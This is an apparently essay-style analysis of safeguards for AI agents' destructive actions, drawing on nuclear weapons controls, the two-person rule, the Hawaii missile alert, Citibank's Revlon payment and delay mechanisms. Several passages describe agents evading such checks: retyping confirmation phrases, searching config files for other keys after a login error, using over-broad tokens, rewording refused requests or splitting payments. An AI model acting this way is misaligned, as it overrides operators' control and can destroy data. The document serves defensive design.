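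The official history is better evidence than either side's recollection. The command removed the code from the control centres in 1977, so the code must have been there before then. The Air Force's denial might be accurate in a narrow sense if the Air Force regards a row of zeros as a blank setting rather than a code. Either way, before 1977 the lock did not depend on a secret kept from the crew.

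That does not mean one officer could have started a war, since a launch also required two people to turn keys and crews had to verify launch codes kept in safes, according to HuffPost. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO commands, not Minuteman, though popular accounts tend to present the zeros as defiance of it. Today, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching the missiles, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

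### Why a typed phrase is a weak signal from an agent

Many software tools make users type a phrase before a destructive command runs, often the name of the thing they are about to delete. The phrase resembles a unique signal because a stray click will not produce it and because a faulty script that leaves the name blank will fail the check.

An AI agent can easily produce the phrase, because language models are made to write suitable text. If the tool displays the phrase, the agent can read it and type it back. A one-in-a-million chance of random pulses producing the right pattern offers no protection against a requester that can read the answer. The phrase also wouldn't catch the mistake with "customers-v1", because the agent has the name right but is wrong about what the database is for.

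Stevens worried about a milder form of this problem. He feared the military's thorough manuals and training could teach a bad actor too much about how the weapons worked, and he recommended giving less detail to fewer people. A company can rarely withhold such detail from an agent, because the agent needs a tool's documentation to use the tool, and the documentation usually explains the confirmation step.

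Two rules for the unique signal still apply to AI agents. The intent signal must come from a human and from outside the weapon. A company can do the same for an agent by showing the phrase on a person's phone, where the agent cannot see it, and accepting an answer only from there. One wrong signal should also lock the gate until a person resets it, whereas most software lets a user try again at once.

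### A separate credential for each action

A permissive action link guards against the possibility that whoever holds the weapon may be the danger. *Insuring Every Action* applies the same precaution to agents through signed tokens, each valid for a single action. An agent can read every manual and still lack the credential to delete "customers-v1", much as a crew after 1977 could know the whole launch procedure and still lack the code.

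The check should take place as close to the target as possible. A permissive action link is part of the weapon and stays with it if someone steals it. Similarly, the database service itself should require the credential rather than rely on a check in the agent's harness. Wiesner's hardest case would still remain, because an agent controlling the machine that stores the data may be able to erase the files without going through the database service.

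A credential for a single action is also safer than one that grants general access. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that US nuclear controls concentrate on preventing use before the president authorizes it, and that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. An agent's session can have a similar weakness if a person's approval of the first deletion gives the agent permission to delete for the rest of the task. In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, the agent used a token that allowed far more than its task required.

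Rehearsals need their own credentials too. In the 1980s, Stevens objected to the Army's plans for its Pershing II missile, partly because practice countdowns ran until one second before take-off. An Army captain solved this by proposing a safe-and-arm device in the missile's first stage that would operate only on a coded signal. Many software tools offer a dry run, which shows what a command would do without carrying it out. The dry run may differ from the real command by one option. If an agent rehearses a deletion with a read-only credential, leaving out that option will not delete anything.

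Whoever issues the credential must still judge whether the deletion is a good idea, perhaps from the agent's description. The separate credential prevents the agent from acting on its decision alone and leaves a record of who authorized which action.

### Cutting off access when conditions turn abnormal

The closest equivalent to a weak link for an AI agent is a system that disables its access when something unusual happens. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other keys. Like a weak link, the cut-off has to come before the barrier fails, so a monitor could suspend the agent's credentials at the first such search, before it finds a key that would get it past the gate.

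Nuclear safety relies mostly on passive features, which work without anyone noticing the accident or responding to it. For an AI agent, the usual design is an alarm that sends a command to revoke access, but the alarm can break or its message can arrive late. A closer equivalent to a passive feature is a credential that expires every few minutes unless a monitor renews it. If the monitor crashes or loses contact with the agent, access ends automatically.

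A weak link must also survive ordinary handling, or the weapon will not work when needed. Similarly, an agent's monitor must not cut off access over every harmless error. The always/never conflict is usually milder for agents than for weapons. If a false alarm stops an agent from cleaning up old databases, someone can restart the job the next morning, so the operator can use a sensitive trigger. Urgent jobs, such as cancelling a stolen password, are the exception.

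Any heat that threatens the strong link also destroys the weak link, but software has no equivalent. A monitor therefore has to infer trouble from an agent's behaviour, and an agent can pursue a mistaken or hijacked plan without doing anything that looks unusual. For example, the deletion of "customers-v1" might be one routine call in an orderly session.

A weapon is safest when it can no longer detonate, but disabling an agent partway through a task can leave things unsafe. An agent that loses access halfway through moving a customer database, for example, may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. The operator would need to arrange the work so that it can stop at any point without damage, or give a person the means to finish or reverse it. Recovery also carries risks. After a warhead fell about 75 feet inside a Minuteman silo in December 1964, Sandia's investigators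 concluded that removing it carelessly could have caused a serious mishap.

### Codes within easy reach

The Minuteman episode shows a weakness that coded locks and per-action credentials share. Both work only if someone other than the launch crew or the agent holds the secret, but people who expect to act in a hurry want it close by. A launch crew might have minutes to respond to an order, and a company's engineers might need to fix a website at 3 a.m. while the approver is asleep. An engineer might then save the approver's key on the server where the agent runs, or issue a token that never expires. Either shortcut lets the agent open the gate itself, even though the gate still appears in the company's security documents.

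Rules alone may not be enough. Blair writes that Minuteman crews had long slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. According to the official history he quotes, the code was moved out of the control centres in 1977 because Strategic Air Command wanted to let one crew member sleep during a shift and needed a way to prevent the other from launching alone. A company that wants its agents to work overnight without supervision has a similar reason to pay for separate credentials, which would let it have fewer people watching.

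A system for gating agent actions also needs an emergency route that people will use instead of a hidden copy of the key. A 1959 Sandia study mentioned one possibility for bombers, a "war-peace" switch behind a glass barrier like a fire alarm's. Anyone in the cockpit could have broken the glass quickly, but not by accident or without leaving a trace. A company's equivalent would be an emergency credential in a store that the agent cannot reach. An engineer could take it out in seconds. The system would then notify colleagues, and the credential would expire within the hour.

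## The two-person rule

A coded lock keeps out people who lack the code, but eventually somebody has both the code and the weapon. The two-person rule limits what that person can do alone by requiring a second qualified person to be present, and either of them can stop the work. Banks, hospitals and software companies use versions of the rule, and it is an obvious candidate for gating the riskiest actions of AI agents. Its record outside nuclear weapons is mixed, partly because the second person often knows nothing that the first doesn't.

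### Two people and one weapon

The Department of Defense requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, whether for maintenance, transport, or launch. Each must know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorized act. A guard with a security clearance would not count as the second person if they could not tell a routine electrical test from sabotage.

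The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) applies the rule to places as well as tasks. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation. A team may break the rule if an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon's security, but a war-plan exercise does not count as one. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the rule as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

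Both departments also screen the people who do this work. Before someone starts, officials investigate their background, review medical and personnel records, check qualifications and interview them. They repeat the evaluation periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

These measures work best against a careless technician or a lone saboteur. They are much less effective against two people who conspire or who both believe the same forged order. They also require both people to be awake, which Blair says was often not the case in Minuteman crews.

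### Two keys in software and banking

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the rule into computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out design principles engineers still use. One of these, separation of privilege, is that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. If different people, organizations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command.

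The two-person rule guards against accidents and breaches of trust, but it protects less well against deception than its proponents expected. A single false account can deceive both keyholders if they both rely on it. An AI agent that writes the request both approvers read can mislead them without intending to.

In our example, the database service could refuse to delete "customers-v1" without one credential from the team that runs the servers and another from the team that owns the data. This is separation of privilege only if no single person or agent can obtain both credentials, including an agent that runs under an administrator's account.

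Banks call their version maker and checker. The maker enters a payment, and the checker, using a separate login, compares it with the instructions and releases it. The software prevents the maker from releasing their own payment, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. The checker can also catch honest mistakes, but one who only reviews the maker's screen, without going back to the customer's original instruction, may miss an error in how the maker read it.

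### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, radios and televisions across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that oversees the alert systems.

A supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a change of shift by phoning the incoming warning officers and playing a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it said "this is not a drill", a sentence taken from the script for a real alert. Three officers heard it over a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". The incoming shift's supervisor had misunderstood the plan and was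 not in the room.

The officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He clicked yes, and the alert went out at 8:07.

The prompt could hardly have helped. If the officer believed a missile was coming, he would have been sure that he wanted to send the alert. He declined to speak to the FCC, so he may instead have picked the wrong item by accident, but the prompt was no better suited to catching that error, because it used the same wording for tests and real alerts and did not show the message again. A confirmation prompt relies on the person who made a mistake to notice it, and this one gave him no new information to help him do so.

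The other officers had heard the word "exercise" and knew it was a drill, so a colleague could have stopped the sender, but no procedure required him to consult anyone. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only the sender was mistaken. That seems right, although it was lucky that nobody else had misheard the call. US Pacific Command, the headquarters the drill caller had impersonated, already knew there was no missile, so a second officer who checked with it would have had better evidence than one who relied on the recording.

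The agency cancelled further transmission at 8:12, but this did not recall the messages already on people's phones or tell anyone that the danger was over. Staff had no procedure for correcting a false alert. They first reached the public through social media, and did not send a correction over the alert systems until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

The agency then changed its rules so that two credentialed warning officers must sign in and validate every alert and test. It also prepared a template for corrections and asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from real alerts. The FCC planned to recommend that other authorities have more than one credentialed person validate the content of high-impact alerts, which is a better check than a second click on the same button. Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports that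 the FCC's final report advised against using the phrase "this is not a drill" during drills.

A second sign-off leaves people less time to take shelter from a real missile. Requiring two officers for tests as well gives them practice, but it may also teach them that the second sign-off is a formality.

### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan of about $1.8 billion to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them almost $900 million, mostly its own money, which was enough to repay their share of the loan in full. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan explained how this happened in his February 2021 ruling.

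Citibank was also handling an exchange of some lenders' holdings, and its loan software could not easily pay the other lenders interest alone. Staff had to enter the transaction as if the bank were paying off the loan, then divert the principal to a "wash account" that would keep the money inside the bank. According to the manual, they had to set three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", to the wash account, but they set only "principal".

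The bank required three people to approve such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. A contractor in India entered the payment and a second contractor checked it. A Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, saying that the principal was going to the wash account. All three believed that setting the "principal" field was enough to send it there.

The software warned that money was about to leave the bank but did not give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning would have been correct even if the staff had set every field properly.

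This is the common-mode failure that Fowler warned about in munitions. The approvers had separate logins and jobs, and none of them could send the money alone, but the process did not protect against a mistaken belief that they all held. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about the software could have caught the error if they had seen the total leaving the bank and known it should be about $7.8 million.

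Staff found the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned their money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed his decision on September 8, 2022. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the lenders should have suspected an error, partly because Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records settlements with all ten remaining lenders that December, 28 months after the payment. Errors this large are rare, but Dickinson Law counts five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars.

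### Double checks of medicines in hospitals

Hospitals offer better evidence of how often a second person helps, which two well-documented failures don't show. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient, and researchers have counted the errors.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on the practice, points out that the checks vary a great deal. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares the answer and the second confirms it, but the paperwork can look the same as for an independent check.

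*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) systematically reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studied whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

Later papers differ on what this means. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* describes the review as showing that double checks, as nurses carry them out, are ineffective. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a review that found too little evidence to tell. That is the safer reading of such a small and uneven set of studies. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes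 towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At those rates, a hospital would need about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at the checks themselves. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records. The table shows the 3,563 doses for which the hospital required a double check.

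| Type of check observed by Westbrook and colleagues | Doses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always complied nominally with the policy, but almost none of their checks were independent. Among these doses, double checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with double checking (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 21% higher). The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence helps.

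For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps nurses pay more attention when something worries them enough to ask for a check. Or perhaps more careful nurses ask for more checks and also make fewer errors, which an observational study can't easily rule out.

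Staff who take part in a double check may still skip most of it. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulated opioid exercise in which participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. They checked the dose more often than any other item, but fewer than half did so. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists barriers that include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. An engineer who has to approve a request from a colleague's agent in the middle of other work faces much the same conditions.

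### When more guards make security worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each guard may relax, believing the others will catch an intruder, which he calls social shirking. An added guard may also be a thief or saboteur, with access that outsiders lack. And managers who feel safer may take greater risks, such as moving material more often.

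The benefit of a second checker disappears if both people relax enough. Suppose a lone checker misses 10% of wrong actions. Two equally careful checkers whose lapses are unrelated would together miss 1%. If each relaxes enough to miss 30%, together they miss 9%, which is barely better than the lone checker. If each misses 40%, together they miss 16%, more than one careful checker would.

A 2007 case fits Sagan's concern. Airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Several groups should have verified the load before take-off, but none did so properly. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realized the warheads were missing from storage.

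The best reply to Sagan is that these effects depend on whether the added people can each act alone or must agree before anyone can act. If one guard in 1,000 is a thief and each guard can reach the material alone, hiring ten guards creates about a 1% chance of employing at least one thief with access. Under a two-person rule, the thief also needs a partner who is dishonest or not paying attention.

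Shirking also depends on whether anyone can tell who did the work. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies and found that people generally put in less effort as part of a group. The size of the effect depended strongly on whether others could evaluate each person's contribution, which was among the strongest influences. An organization can therefore record each approver's decision separately and sometimes insert a test request that should be refused. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. An approver who lets a test request through gets quick feedback, and managers learn how often the check works.

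This reply answers the charge of shirking fairly well, but it would not have prevented Citibank's error, because three attentive people can still share a mistaken belief about which fields to set. And if a company gives its agents wider powers because two people now approve their actions, the added risk may outweigh the added protection, as Sagan's third argument suggests.

### The EU's requirement for biometric identification

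Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require two people to verify the output of remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from features such as their faces, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The legal text, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo would not be covered.

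The European Commission's *Article 14* prohibits an organization using such a system from acting or deciding on the basis of a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The text specifies natural persons, so an AI model cannot take either role.

The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies have some of the most obvious uses for these systems, so the exception's practical reach will depend heavily on national governments.

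*Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's introductory text, adds that the two people may work for the same organization or different ones, and that one of them may be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed a match, but not whether the second compared the faces or merely accepted the first's conclusion, a difference that the hospital studies suggest matters.

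The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to December 2, 2027 and left the wording of Article 14(5) unchanged. Systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

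An ordinary deletion or payment by an AI agent falls outside Article 14(5). The rule would matter if, say, a company's agent used a face-recognition match to bar someone from a building.

### Two approvers for an agent's action

Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve the deletion of "customers-v1", and the agent sends both the same summary, which describes the database as an unused copy with a recent backup. If the description is wrong, both engineers are in the same position as the Citibank approvers. The second might notice an odd sentence in the summary that the first overlooked, but neither can learn from it what the agent left out.

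A second approver adds more by working from different evidence. The table gives three examples.

| Agent's proposed action | Evidence for the first approver | Evidence for the second approver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete "customers-v1" | The user's instruction and the exact command | The database's own log of which programs still read from it |
| Pay a supplier | The invoice and the purchase order | The total leaving the account and the bank details already on file |
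| Give a contractor administrator access | The manager's request | The contract's end date and the access the contractor already has |

The second approver should reach a conclusion before seeing the first one's. If an agent claims that a database is unused, the gate could have the approver list which programs still use it, then compare the answer with the claim. Asking the approver to confirm the claim would prime them, much as a nurse who reads a dose aloud primes the colleague checking it.

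Approvers must also be able to refuse without penalty. If a manager measures them by how quickly they clear requests, or expects them to prove that an action is dangerous before they block it, they have a reason to approve when unsure. A fail-safe gate would treat silence as a refusal and let approvers refuse any request they could not verify. Hawaii's officers can't have the same freedom to wait, because people could die if a missile alert is delayed.

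Companies also need to count the people who approve an action, rather than the accounts. Suppose an agent changes a program under its own account and the engineer who assigned the task approves the change. The records show two accounts, but only one person has judged the change, and that person may be inclined to trust work they asked for. Under the nuclear rule, the agent would not qualify as the second team member, since its operator can't rely on it to detect and report its own wrong act. If an action is dangerous enough to need two people, someone besides the engineer who assigned the task must also approve it. Adding that approval is expensive, and people who already approve many agent actions have little attention left, so companies can require it only for high-consequence actions.

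An agent can also try to get around a refusal by rewording the request and sending it to another engineer who might approve it, or by splitting a large payment into several that each need only one approval. A refusal should therefore apply to the effect of the request, however the agent tries to achieve it. The gate could send any later request to delete "customers-v1" back to the engineer who refused, and add up payments to the same supplier over a week. It could still miss a command that deletes "customers-v1" by erasing the whole disk.

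## Cooling-off periods and delayed execution

The two-person rule requires a second judgement before an action goes ahead. A compulsory delay requires only time, which can help in three ways. An impulse can pass, so that a person who acted in anger or despair changes their mind. New information can arrive. Or someone else can notice the pending action and cancel it. The first needs nothing but a clock, while the other two need somebody to use the time. (The arming delay in a munition does none of these, since it only buys distance.)

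### Letting an impulse pass

Most US states have at some time made handgun buyers wait before collecting the gun, typically for two to seven days. The theory is that rage and suicidal impulses tend to fade, so a buyer who would have used the gun immediately may no longer want to when the wait ends.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, tested this against every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states. In simplified form, their model is

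log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background check + other factors + error

The state effect accounts for constant differences between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that happened everywhere at once. The model also controls for other factors, including alcohol consumption, poverty, income and age. β measures the remaining change associated with the waiting period. The model's estimates were 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state, and 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides.

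States that choose to adopt a waiting period may differ from those that don't, so the researchers also studied states that federal law required to have one. The Brady Act imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from February 1994 until November 1998, when an instant background check replaced it. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17%, and the estimated reduction in gun suicides was 6%. Non-gun homicides did not rise significantly, so would-be killers apparently did not switch to other methods.

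The suicide result disappears when the model lets each state follow its own long-term trend. The paper also acknowledges that no model can control for everything that changed differently from state to state, such as policing tactics, drug use and exposure to lead. NRA-ILA (2018), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, also criticized the choice of variables. It has an interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable because the paper does not control for household gun ownership. RAND (2026), a research organization that spent a decade reviewing gun policy, found that household gun ownership tracks 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states.

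Later work makes the 17% look too high. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a 2024 analysis of six types of gun law, estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 1% from the fifth year onward. Its 95% interval was 13% fewer to 14% more, which excludes a 17% reduction. *Impulse purchases, gun ownership, and homicides* used a six-month nationwide surge in gun demand in 2012 and 2013. Handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchase, and homicide rates there were 2% lower by comparison. The difference coincided mainly with fewer impulsive assaults, which is the best evidence here that the delay works as its supporters expect.

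The case is somewhat stronger for suicide. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides as moderate. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found a 12% reduction, with longer waits preventing more deaths. But some of their other results are odd. When states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5% but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, which a gun law can hardly explain. They also report that deaths fell by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people but by only 0.92 per 100,000 in the whole population. These figures are hard to reconcile because most Americans are white.

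A 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley, summarized in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found that the waiting periods reduced suicide rates by about 5%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Buyers closer to the border could avoid the delay by driving across it.

### Holding a payment to learn more

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks a bank customer into sending money. Checking the customer's identity does not help, because the real customer logged in and made the payment. The bank needs to know what the customer was told and by whom, and it may take a few days to find out.

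British law used to leave little time for this. A payment usually had to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, according to the government's explanatory memorandum (available from Better Regulation). Since 30 October 2024, regulations have let the sender's bank hold certain payments for up to 72 hours more. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day. It must also need the time to make enquiries with the customer or another relevant party, and it may hold the payment no longer than necessary.

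The hold can also give an impulse time to pass. EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time* quotes a Treasury minister as saying it would help banks "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent." By phoning the customer, the bank might learn the fraudster's story and give the customer a reason to doubt it. But a customer who still believes the story may confirm the payment, so the bank also needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the bank that holds the receiving account.

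Most people whose payments a bank delays could be honest customers with a deposit or a builder's bill to pay. In *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected*, the consumer group Which? supported the rules but warned against impeding legitimate payments. *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* required banks to tell customers about a delay, the reasons for it and what information would help resolve it. It also extended the bank's liability to costs arising from the delay, whether or not the payment eventually went through, which gives banks a reason not to delay payments carelessly.

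### Time to notice and cancel

Companies that store encrypted data in the cloud often leave the encryption keys with the cloud provider. Deleting a key makes everything encrypted under it permanently unreadable, even if the data is backed up. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it deletes a key at their request. The default is 30 days, and the customer can cancel the deletion before the period ends.

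AWS disables the key as soon as the wait begins. If a program still needs the key, its next attempt to use it will fail, probably while there is still time to cancel. The customer can also set an alarm that goes off when a person or program tries to use the key. These warnings matter because AWS does not record which data a key has encrypted, so nobody can look up what a deletion would destroy. The screen where a customer schedules the deletion does show when each key was last used.

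The warning can miss people and programs that still depend on a key. A program may hold a working key that the main key protects, and it can keep running normally until it needs the main key again. Some keys come in pairs, with a public half that locks messages and a private half that opens them. Anyone who has downloaded the public half can keep locking messages during and after the wait without an error or notice, and the alarm cannot detect this. Nobody can open those messages once AWS destroys the private half.

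Financial services that run on blockchains use a similar delay, called a timelock. The money sits in programs called smart contracts, and holders of the service's tokens vote on changes to these programs. A timelock holds an approved change for a set period before it takes effect. According to Tally, a newsletter about such votes, the delay lets users protect themselves against a malicious change or withdraw if they dislike one.

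### One delay in the wrong place and one with no way around it

Beanstalk was a blockchain project that issued a currency meant to hold a steady value. It had an emergency route that let a proposal take effect after 24 hours if it had enough votes. In April 2022 an attacker filed a proposal to transfer the project's assets and waited out the 24 hours. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the attacker then used a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, to gain enough voting power to pass the proposal.

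Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the decisive vote. The proposal was public during that time but lacked the votes to pass, and the transaction that supplied them also transferred the money out. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's account, reports the theft of about $77 million in users' assets. The team learned of the attack immediately and paused the system, but too late to stop the transfer. CertiK puts the total loss at about $182 million.

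In its summary of the attack, quoted in The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*, the project blamed a vote-counting method that did not guard against flash loans. When Beanstalk Farms (2022) published new rules that June, it kept a 24-hour route for proposals with more than two-thirds support but required five of nine human signers to carry out a decision. The signers could disregard a vote that an attacker had distorted.

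Compound, a lending service, had the opposite problem. On September 29, 2021, an update called Proposal 62 took effect and let some users claim far more of the service's COMP tokens than they had earned. In a statement included in NewsBTC's *Compound Finance Suffers Bug*, founder Robert Leshner explained that nobody could switch off the payouts. Any change had to go through a seven-day process of review, voting and timelock. Within hours, someone submitted a proposal to suspend the rewards, but it could not take effect for a week.

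Tally judged that the delay had "significantly hampered" the response. At first, people thought at most 280,000 tokens were at risk, but more kept flowing into the faulty contract, and the total reached about 480,000. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that after a repair took effect on October 8, users had returned 163,000 tokens, another 130,000 had never left the contract, and about 200,000 were still missing. Tally had estimated slightly fewer missing tokens and valued them at about $60 million.

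The faulty update had been through the same process. Several community members had vetted it, and it passed by 729,781 votes to none. The delay gave people time to find the bug, but they missed it, and the delay then held up the repair. It did help during the crisis by leaving time to replace the first proposed repair, which would have broken other companies' services that claimed rewards automatically. Its author withdrew it on October 6 in favour of one that avoided the problem.

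Tally suggested a faster emergency route that would require more votes. A higher threshold offers little protection against someone who can borrow the votes, as Beanstalk's attacker did. Limiting what the emergency route can do would be safer. A route that could only pause payouts would have helped Compound on the first day and been useless to an attacker who wanted to move money out. Pausing also has drawbacks, which is partly why 13% of the votes on Compound's first proposal were against it, but the service can resume payouts later.

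### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worth having when

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that someone notices and cancels it in time, L is the loss this would prevent, and C is the cost of waiting. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, people notice 90% of the wrong ones within 48 hours, and each causes a loss of $200,000. A 48-hour delay then saves 0.001 × 0.9 × $200,000, or $180 per deletion on average. It is worth having if waiting costs less than that. If nobody is watching, d is zero and the delay saves nothing, though the company still pays for the wait.

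The formula can also help choose the length of the delay. The table assumes that an unnoticed error is equally likely to come to light in any hour, with a 90% chance of coming to light within 48 hours, and that each hour of waiting costs $1.

| Delay | Errors noticed | Average saving per deletion | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 68% | $137 | $24 | $113 |
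| 48 hours | 90% | $180 | $48 | $132 |
| 96 hours | 99% | $198 | $96 | $102 |
| 7 days | Almost 100% | $200 | $168 | $32 |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | $200 | $720 | −$520 |

Under these assumptions the best delay is about two days, and doubling it does more harm than good. Real errors don't surface so evenly. If the only program that reads a database prepares invoices at the end of the month, errors may stay hidden throughout a week's delay and all surface on the last day of a month's delay. That is a reason to choose the 30-day wait for an encryption key over the 7-day minimum, especially since keeping an unwanted key for a few more weeks does little harm.

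C is high for banks because holding every payment would disrupt ordinary life. The British rules therefore allow holds only on suspicious payments, for which p is much higher. In a case like Compound's, C includes the losses that continue until the repair takes effect, which can easily exceed anything the delay might save.

### Delaying an agent's actions

An AI agent does not act in anger, so it does not need time to calm down. If it decides to delete the database "customers-v1" and nothing changes for 48 hours, it has no new reason to decide otherwise. A delay could help if the user gave the instruction in anger, for example by telling the agent to erase the files of a colleague they were angry with. For the agent's own mistakes, only the other two uses of a delay apply, and both depend on what happens during the wait.

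The AWS method is a form of soft delete, and it suits agents well. After the agent's request is approved, the storage service could block access to the "customers-v1" database. If the company's website still reads from the database, the site will fail, which provides evidence from outside the agent, and an engineer can restore access. Because a mistake would cause an outage, the block should begin when someone is at work to deal with it.

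A list of pending actions is a much weaker safeguard, because an agent can fill it faster than anyone can read it. Suppose a company's agents schedule 1,000 deletions a day and one reviewer can examine 200 of them. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in those 200, the review catches only 18% of all errors, and the saving falls from $180 to $36 per deletion. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer would also see only about one error every five days, which makes it hard to stay alert. The gate could refuse to accept more delayed actions than people can review, or notify the owner of each database instead of one reviewer. Alarms triggered by attempted use work better for large queues, because people need to respond only when something still depends on a queued item.

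The agent must not control the waiting period. AWS requires a wait of at least seven days, so an agent with permission to delete keys could choose the minimum but could not set the wait to zero. The wait should also begin after approval. An agent that plans ahead might file a request long before it needs the result, and a wait that starts at filing could end before anyone approves the request. Beanstalk's attacker deliberately used up its 24-hour delay in roughly this way. Every route to the same result also needs the same delay. Gun buyers near a state border have to drive to avoid a waiting period, but an agent may need only a different command. In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, the agent's command was not subject to a 48-hour deletion window.

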